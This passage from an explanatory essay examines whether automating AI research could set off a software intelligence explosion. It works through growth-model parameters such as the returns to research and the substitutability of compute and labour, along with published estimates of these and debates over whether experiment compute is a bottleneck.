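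Something that limits the economy may not limit AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Such work could prevent explosive economic growth, but almost none of it is part of developing a better algorithm.

Productivity can grow much faster in one industry than in the rest of the economy. In the US computer and electronics industry, it grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. In private business as a whole, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Chips kept improving despite slow progress in hairdressing and construction, but because of that slow progress, better chips raised average incomes much less than one might have expected.

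The weak-link argument could still apply inside an AI company, where thinking and experiment compute may be complements. But the figure of 0.3 need not hold there, because it describes how businesses across the economy combine capital and labour. Replacing experiments with thought may be easier or harder than that figure implies.

Researchers can also drop a task altogether. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks is fixed. People can invent new ways to do a task, but they still have to do it. Farmers, for example, still till the soil, but with satellite-guided tractors. Research is more flexible, since an old result can make a new experiment unnecessary. Skipping tasks can't remove every weak link, since somebody must eventually train and test a new AI model, but it can make the remaining ones slow progress much less.

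### Learning from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on what happens after invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. They think the outside world limits how fast the later stages can go.

One argument is that AI systems have to learn some skills in the real world, which is slow. A program can safely play millions of games of Go against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Companies therefore have to start small, collect data, fix failures and expand gradually, and this has taken many years. Much of what workers know is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it from text. Adoption adds another delay. Factories took about 40 years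 to get most of the benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around electric motors.

These delays matter less when the user is the AI company itself. It already has the computers and the expertise, it can try an unreliable system without endangering the public, and it doesn't have to persuade a customer. Anthropic switched to mostly AI-written code in less than a year and a half, compared with the 40 years that factories needed. This shows how quickly the company adopted AI, not how much faster its research went.

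Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for abilities that AI systems can learn only outside the company developing them. An AI system can practise programming on the company's computers at any hour. To become a good doctor or manager, it may need to see how its decisions turn out, and faster thinking doesn't make patients or businesses respond sooner.

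## Two quantities that decide the matter in growth models

In most growth models, whether AI progress would keep accelerating depends on two numbers. The first is how much extra research better algorithms make possible, relative to how much extra research the next improvement requires. The second is how well additional thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Nobody knows either with much precision, and modest changes in them lead to very different forecasts.

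### Research that produces more researchers

Recent models mostly adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on weak links and AI. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *R* is research effort.

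The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much faster improvements come when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the rate by only about half, because researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort keeps producing the same percentage gain each year. If it is above 0, the same gain takes more and more effort.

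Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays constant, and this rate falls as *A* rises if *β* is above 0.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. If a better algorithm lets an equally capable system run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research effort is then chips multiplied by efficiency, or *R* = *C* × *A*, and the growth rate becomes

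*C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if *λ* is smaller, growth fades. Modellers usually express this with the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, the returns to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. With an *r* of 2, doubling the input doubles efficiency twice, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. With an *r* of 0.5, they can run only 1.4 times as many, too few to keep up the pace. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β* instead. It passes 1 in the same cases, but its other values mean something different.)

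The table shows what this does to the pace of progress if *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| *r* | *β* | Time for the eleventh doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 32 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 weeks | 2.3 years |

An *r* slightly above 1 makes little difference at first. At 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes only about a quarter less time than with steady growth.

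An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a year of very rapid progress either. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 1,000. With *λ* at 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 63 times faster. Even if *r* is only 0.5, a thousandfold efficiency gain that would have taken five years at the old pace then takes about one year. The next thousandfold gain takes around 60 years. Forecasts of an explosion and forecasts of a slowdown could therefore both be correct, for different periods.

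The size of this initial jump depends heavily on *λ*, and a single value may not hold for very large numbers of AI researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less to the ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, those gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If AI research consists mostly of hard problems, a thousandfold increase in copies would be worth far less than a factor of 63. However, Naam says he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like.

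### How well thinking replaces computing

The calculation so far treats research effort as if it consisted only of thinking. In practice it also takes experiments, and the number of chips available for them may not grow. Economists often combine two such inputs with the formula

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

*Y* is the research effort that the two inputs produce together, and it replaces *R* above. *K* is experiment compute, *L* is cognitive labour, and *α* (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*). The formula for *Y* is undefined at *ρ* = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as *ρ* approaches 0, it approaches *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), the case where σ = 1.

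Amdahl's law is the special case of this formula with *ρ* = −1 and *K* = 1. The formula then becomes 1/(*α* + (1 − *α*)/*L*), where *α* is the share of time that cannot be sped up. The 100-day development cycle with 40 days of waiting therefore corresponds to σ = 0.5 and *α* = 0.4, and its speed-up limit of 2.5 is the ceiling on research effort.

In the next table, experiment compute stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight (*α* = 0.5), and cognitive labour grows by a factor of 10, 100 or 10,000.

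| *ρ* | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

When *ρ* is −0.5, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a ceiling on output of 0.5^(−2) = 4. A hundred times as much labour already raises output to most of that ceiling. When *ρ* is 0 or more, there is no ceiling.

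The last three rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but with 10,000 times the labour the highest is about 650 times the lowest. A company whose research staff has grown tenfold could therefore have trouble telling from its records which row describes it, although the difference would matter a great deal once it automated the work.

Either result is plausible. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the two inputs are complements (σ below 1), self-improvement stalls for lack of research compute, even if the AI systems doing the research keep improving. But they note that better-designed and better-chosen experiments could make up for some of the missing compute. Their attempt to measure σ in AI companies is part of the evidence on experiment compute.

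### The two conditions together

Adding experiments to the model raises the value of *r* needed for acceleration. Suppose *ρ* is 0 and labour has a one-third share, so that *R* = *K*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3). Better algorithms increase *L* in proportion to *A*, while *K* stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to *A*^(1/3), and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*/3 − *β*). The growth rate rises only if *λ*/3 is larger than *β*, so *r* must exceed 3.

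One-third is a plausible figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If the company divides its budget badly, the shares still show how valuable it believes each input is.

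For progress to accelerate, *r* multiplied by labour's share, in this sense, must exceed 1. The share is constant when *ρ* is 0, but otherwise it changes as AI labour becomes plentiful. In the example with equal weights, the share starts at one-half, so *r* must at first exceed 2 whatever *ρ* is. After a hundredfold rise in labour, the threshold is still 2 if *ρ* is 0, but has risen to 11 if *ρ* is −0.5 and fallen to 1.1 if *ρ* is 0.5. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

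Two assumptions make these thresholds higher than they might be in practice. The first is that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they do, the same chips can run more experiments, and *K* in effect grows along with *L*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reports that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past. If both inputs grew in proportion to *A*, the condition would return to *r* above 1. But if useful experiments have to get larger as models do, some or all of this gain disappears.

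The other assumption is that the stock of chips never grows. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive, and an economy whose rising output pays for more research. These two feedback loops can offset diminishing returns to ideas. An *r* too low for a software intelligence explosion could therefore be high enough for a slower one that also uses new chips and factories.

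### Evidence from other industries

The most common way to estimate *r* is to compare two growth rates. If a technology improves at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, so *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times the growth rate of the technology. Dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of effort then gives *λ*/*β*, which is *r*.

Bloom and colleagues made such comparisons across a wide range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and concluded from them that ideas are getting harder to find. Their best-known case is Moore's law. They compared research spending at dozens of semiconductor firms with growth in chip density of about 35% a year, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk article that disputes their conclusion.

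Research effort on chips rose by only about 7% a year, so *r* comes out at roughly 5. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, which happens whenever *β* is above 0, but progress can still feed on itself if *β* is below *λ*. People did the research, and denser chips did not increase the number of people, so chip research did not explode.

The estimate for the economy as a whole is much less favourable. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, another critical essay, puts the paper's value of *β* at around 3. If *λ* is 1, *r* is about one-third. The gap between 5 and one-third partly reflects different units, since doubling chip density is a much smaller achievement than doubling the whole economy's productivity. For AI, the relevant unit is how much additional research an improvement makes possible.

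Measuring research effort also takes more than counting people. A text published by the OECD explains that Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by scientists' wages to get an "effective number of researchers", so money spent on equipment counts as extra scientists. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study that reached a different conclusion. Fort and colleagues examined over four decades of data on US firms and found that, if anything, firms were getting more ideas per dollar of research. They used patents to count ideas, and it is unclear how well patents measure the kind of progress that matters here.

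### Estimates for AI

For AI itself, Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Rougher estimates over shorter periods are 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. The central estimate for training language models from 2012 to 2023 is 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running models.

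They then compared this with growth in the number of human researchers, their stand-in for research effort. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated a value of almost exactly 1. They assumed that efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also assumed that research input triples every year, because the staff of leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips had both been growing at about that rate.

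The next table shows how much *r* depends on these choices. The efficiency figures come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, except the fourfold figure, which comes from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time. Dividing the logarithms gives the values of *r*.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What it describes | *r* if research input doubles each year | *r* if it triples |
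|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | Training and running language models | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Published figures are thus compatible with an *r* of 0.4 or 3.3, and the problems behind this range are hard to fix. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of a model's improvement comes from extra training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. This requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and companies have published little about that since 2024. The first two rows, from work by Gundlach and colleagues, also show that the estimate depends on the size of the model.

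Some software progress doesn't appear as efficiency. When OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, for example, the model became much more useful, but Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to quantify the improvement. They think such gains in capability may have contributed more to AI progress than gains in efficiency. Leaving out capability gains makes estimates of *r* too low.

Measures of research input can be too high or too low. Company headcounts include sales and support staff, but they omit experiment compute. If compute grew faster than staff, omitting it makes *r* look too high. AI systems have also recently become a research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies much faster growth in research input, but they could not include this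 use of AI because companies don't publish how much they spend on it.

Even perfect records might not be enough, because the comparison of growth rates assumes steady progress, which Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to continue if self-improvement takes off. A steady trend also shows only the ratio of *λ* to *β*. An *r* of 1.2 could come from values of 0.6 and 0.5 or from 0.12 and 0.1. In the second case, a sudden thousandfold increase in research effort would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.3.

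Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating such numbers in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Cunningham and colleagues cite them, along with Eth and Davidson, as finding that past progress in software and AI does not speed up further progress enough to maintain the growth rate by itself. In the growth equation, this means *β* is above 0, so growth would keep slowing if the human workforce stayed constant.

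In 2026, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that AI progress had sped up, but each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. Ideas becoming harder to find makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because *r* can be above 1 even when *β* is above 0, as in the chip industry. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, goes further and estimates that the whole feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a figure that depends on several quantities besides *r*.

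*r* can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two algorithms, only one of which AI systems can improve. If each initially uses half the compute, even perfecting the improvable one only doubles overall efficiency. Measurements taken while that algorithm was improving quickly could show a high *r* shortly before progress stalled. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it is most likely where AI systems can easily check their results, such as in making models run faster.

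### What a model of efficiency leaves out

In the growth equation, AI systems become cheaper to run, so a company can have more of them, but they don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion", and notes that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was the better use of their time.

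That is reasonable for the choice between cheaper and smarter systems. But forecasts from such a model aren't always cautious, because the model can also overestimate what many copies achieve together or omit the experiments they need.

Better thinking could enter the model in several places. An AI system that chose better experiments would get more from the same *K*. One with deeper insight might find improvements that no number of weaker copies would have found, which would appear in the model as a lower *β*. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method, treating higher quality as equivalent to more copies. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. From older estimates of how far extra computing at the time of use can replace extra training, they derive an exchange rate in which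 one more ECI point is worth roughly 16% to 35% more copies. They warn that the older estimates are out of date and come from two studies with different tasks and models. Any fixed exchange rate also assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower quality, which Naam doubts for the hardest problems.

Modellers prefer efficiency largely because it has a natural unit. Doubling efficiency halves the compute needed, but "twice the intelligence" has no agreed meaning. The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress, as it can with chess ratings. Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its average time between failures may go to infinity on a particular date, even though its share of correct answers only reaches 100% on that date.

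Even infinitely efficient AI systems might have limited abilities. Ord doubts that systems built with today's designs and training methods would master every kind of work even with unlimited compute, because much recent progress has come from practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to work, so AI systems could become extremely good at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at other things.

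The growth equation also leaves out delays. In the equation, every small gain in efficiency immediately increases the supply of AI researchers. With an *r* of 2 and the other assumptions in the first table, efficiency becomes infinite after about 2.7 years. In reality, a company has to finish a round of research, and often a training run, before it can use an improvement.

If these cycles have a minimum length, capability cannot become infinite by a definite date, as Ord's argument about generation time showed. Without a minimum, it can do so only if it grows without limit over successive cycles and the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 idea by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AI systems then work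 twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would look like the start of an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it would stay finite however long the pattern continued. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on what happens at capability levels no one has reached. An estimate of *r* above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but he would also want to know how quickly the cycles are getting shorter and how short they can get. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each cycle takes, especially pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

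## Whether AI research is limited by compute for experiments

Suppose an AI researcher suspects that more computer code in the training data would help a language model reason better. No theory of neural networks is exact enough for her to predict whether she is right, so she compares two small models that differ only in their data. She then compares larger ones, since an improvement at one size can disappear at another. Each comparison uses some of her company's limited supply of chips.

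In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues against the objection that AI progress would slow down if the stock of chips were fixed. According to the objection, better researchers can make experiments more efficient only up to a point, after which the number of chips limits the pace of research. Each improvement also takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find.

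In principle, AI researchers could replace experiments entirely with thought. Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example in which an unlimited number of them work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But these researchers also run on chips, and imitating a training run this way would take far more compute than the run itself. The practical question is how much compute they could save with less extreme methods.

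### How much computing experiments use

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. According to press reports, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion that year on "training" compute, plus $1 billion on "research" compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research. Nobody outside the company knows how it separated the two categories, so Epoch added them together to get $5 billion.

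Epoch then estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced around that time cost about $500 million. The least certain estimate is for GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks took 40,000 to 100,000 chips and 90 to 165 days. Even with the highest figures for chips, days and rental price, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

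| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, but also for making artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. These figures are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug their code or prepare the next test.

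Forecasters who expect rapid self-improvement also expect experiments to need a lot of compute. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research. In its *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run its AI systems.

High spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but better thinking might still replace many of them. The supply of compute also isn't currently fixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The compute limit matters most for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without new chips.

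### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* was the first attempt to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at AI companies. It uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Only DeepMind's data go back to 2014.

Their method relies on prices. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. If companies keep the cost of their research as low as possible, the substitution formula implies that

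ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

So σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They got wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it always equalled a third of the compute used to train a company's models, a ratio based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

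This gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips might not stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to get larger as models do. In their second model, researchers combine their labour with the number of experiments they can run near the size of the company's leading models, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. A company that doubles both can't run any more of these experiments than before. With the same data, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without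 more experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same spending can suggest either that compute can replace researchers or that it can't. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same and leading models take 1,000 times as much computing to train. A test at a fixed fraction of the leading model's size now costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If the company just needs compute, it shifted its spending towards an input that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. If it needs experiments near the size of its leading models, it spent a growing share on them even though they had become more expensive, which suggests that the two can't replace each other.

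Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

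They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception, because any value below 1 implies a ceiling on how much additional labour can speed up research. That ceiling would be high. If compute and labour had equal weight, unlimited labour could still make research about 300 times faster. The data are also not precise enough to distinguish 0.89 from 1.

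There are reasons to doubt both models. Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the simple one, but if that model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem for the other model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, but the model is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Whitfill and Wu say its estimate could therefore be "badly wrong".

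The one-third ratio is doubtful. According to Epoch's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would leave σ unchanged, but if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, that could distort both estimates.

A σ of exactly zero is also hard to believe. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant while companies hired many more researchers, the new researchers would have contributed nothing unless the companies had previously been short of people. But once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the second estimate is compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7, which would still imply a low ceiling.

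Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in a longer 2026 paper. On Chan and colleagues' reading of the findings, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as leading models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for an experiment bottleneck, or for several other bottlenecks, overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

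### Counting compute in the returns to research

Even if thought can replace experiments fairly well, the need for compute makes an explosion harder to start. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill showed how much harder. They first estimated *r*, the returns to research, from the history of three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for an explosion if research consists only of thinking.

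Ho and Whitfill then accounted for the compute that experiments need. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59% of the combined amount. After adjustments, such as counting only research staff and including their equity, compute's share rose to about 75%. They settled on two-thirds as their estimate. If σ is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, this cuts the effective returns to a third of their earlier value, or 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating.

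This conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. The highest published estimate of efficiency growth could raise *r* to 3.3, and a third of that is 1.1, just above the required 1. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If the compute needed for an experiment fell half as fast (in percentage terms) as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, *r* would have to exceed 1.5 instead of 3, and part of Ho and Whitfill's range is above 1.5.

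### Davidson's case for a weaker limit

Davidson wrote before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, when critics had to borrow σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculated that with this value, and equal weight on compute and labour, unlimited thinking could make AI research only about six times faster. Other economic estimates put the maximum speed-up between 2 and 100 times. He thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful, so he expects *ρ*, the exponent in the substitution formula, to lie between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

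The ceilings also depend on the weight of compute. Davidson uses one-half, while Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds gives much lower values.

| *ρ* | σ | Ceiling if compute has half the weight | Ceiling if it has two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

With the larger weight of two-thirds, the bottom of Davidson's range falls below the speed he considers implausibly low. Anyone who accepts both that weight and his view of the maximum speed must believe σ is very close to 1.

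His belief that the maximum speed is high is partly an intuition about the point in dispute, and he more or less accepts this when he suggests that a sceptic could argue for a low maximum. But he also gives several reasons why thinking might save compute.

One reason compute might not limit AI research is that experiments can get smaller as algorithms become more efficient. This wouldn't help if only near-frontier experiments mattered, but Davidson replies that researchers might learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller ones. He adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips.

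The historical point concerns the whole world's chips. A leading company could have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments steady by spending more on them as its models grew, or made up for fewer experiments by hiring more researchers. So this history makes it unlikely that only near-frontier experiments matter, but they could still matter a great deal, because some algorithms help only at large scale and small experiments could miss them.

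Better researchers might also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, a σ of 0.7 is hard to accept, because it caps the speedup at six times and would leave no room for improvement beyond the best human team. However, the survey is weak evidence, because it collected only eight guesses about a hypothetical company. The best employees presumably already choose many of the most compute-intensive experiments, so raising everyone else to their level might save less compute than the survey suggests.

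Davidson points out that economic estimates of σ describe what happens when a business gets more workers, not when its workers think faster. Faster thinking would help wherever chips sit idle until someone acts. An AI system could read a result immediately, fix the code and start the next run, which would recover some of the idle time that Denain and Wu describe. But if chips now stand idle half the time, removing all the delays would only double the number of experiments, and any further gain from faster thinking would have to come from better choices.

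Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier over time. He cites a 2003 hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that a business with many new workers and little new equipment is stuck with its old methods at first, but later invents methods that suit its new mix of workers and equipment. If so, σ would be close to 1 over long periods. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. That may be true of changes that need only planning and programming, but a new way of doing research also needs testing. For example, researchers have to train some large models to find out whether small experiments predict what large models will do. Jones's own recent work with Tonetti uses a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole, so it is unclear how far the hypothesis applies even there.

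Another reason to distrust the borrowed values is that economists usually measured them where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. In an intelligence explosion, it would change by a factor of thousands or more. This is a fair criticism of the figure of 0.7, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher, because a formula that fits small changes could just as easily understate the limits on output as overstate them.

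Finally, Davidson argues that AI research can make progress in several ways and needs only one of them to keep working. If experiments on network design require too much compute, researchers might build better scaffolds or use AI systems to produce better training data. This makes it less likely that progress will stop completely. But methods that use little compute might also produce only limited gains, as Ord expects of improvements to scaffolds.

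Davidson concludes that limited compute is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year and without more hardware, and he puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

He expects the choice between a *ρ* of −0.2 and 0 to make little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. His formula suggests that the difference would appear sooner. With equal weights, ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times faster if *ρ* is −0.2 and 3.2 times faster if it is 0. With 1,000 times the labour, research becomes 10 times faster if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times faster if it is 0.

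### Whether today's mix is balanced

These ceilings all assume that both compute and labour are useful at the margin today. A commenter on Davidson's argument objected that this need not be true, using the example of a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Someone could apply the same formula to Bob's company and conclude that billions of brilliant researchers would make it only a few times faster, but real AI companies already show that this is wrong. The commenter thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if companies had a balanced mix now, given that compute has grown much faster than labour.

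This need not be a coincidence, because a company that divides its budget sensibly will keep researchers and compute in balance. Davidson similarly replies that companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either still seems useful. This is a reason to accept today's mix as a starting point. The problem would arise later, when a sudden, large increase in cheap AI labour would upset the balance.

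The commenter's other argument is a stronger objection to a low ceiling. The commenter says that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of people working on leading models by three or four. If σ were well below 1, compute should have become so plentiful that AI companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it, just as computers' share of US business income fell while they became cheaper, but the share AI companies spend on compute has not shrunk.

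Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple version of the formula, but less so if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, and a company has to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number. The disagreement therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models to stay informative, which is the assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two models.

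### How to measure the limit

Without a reliable value for σ, some researchers leave experiments out of their models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only how AI thinking replaces human thinking, but notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour.

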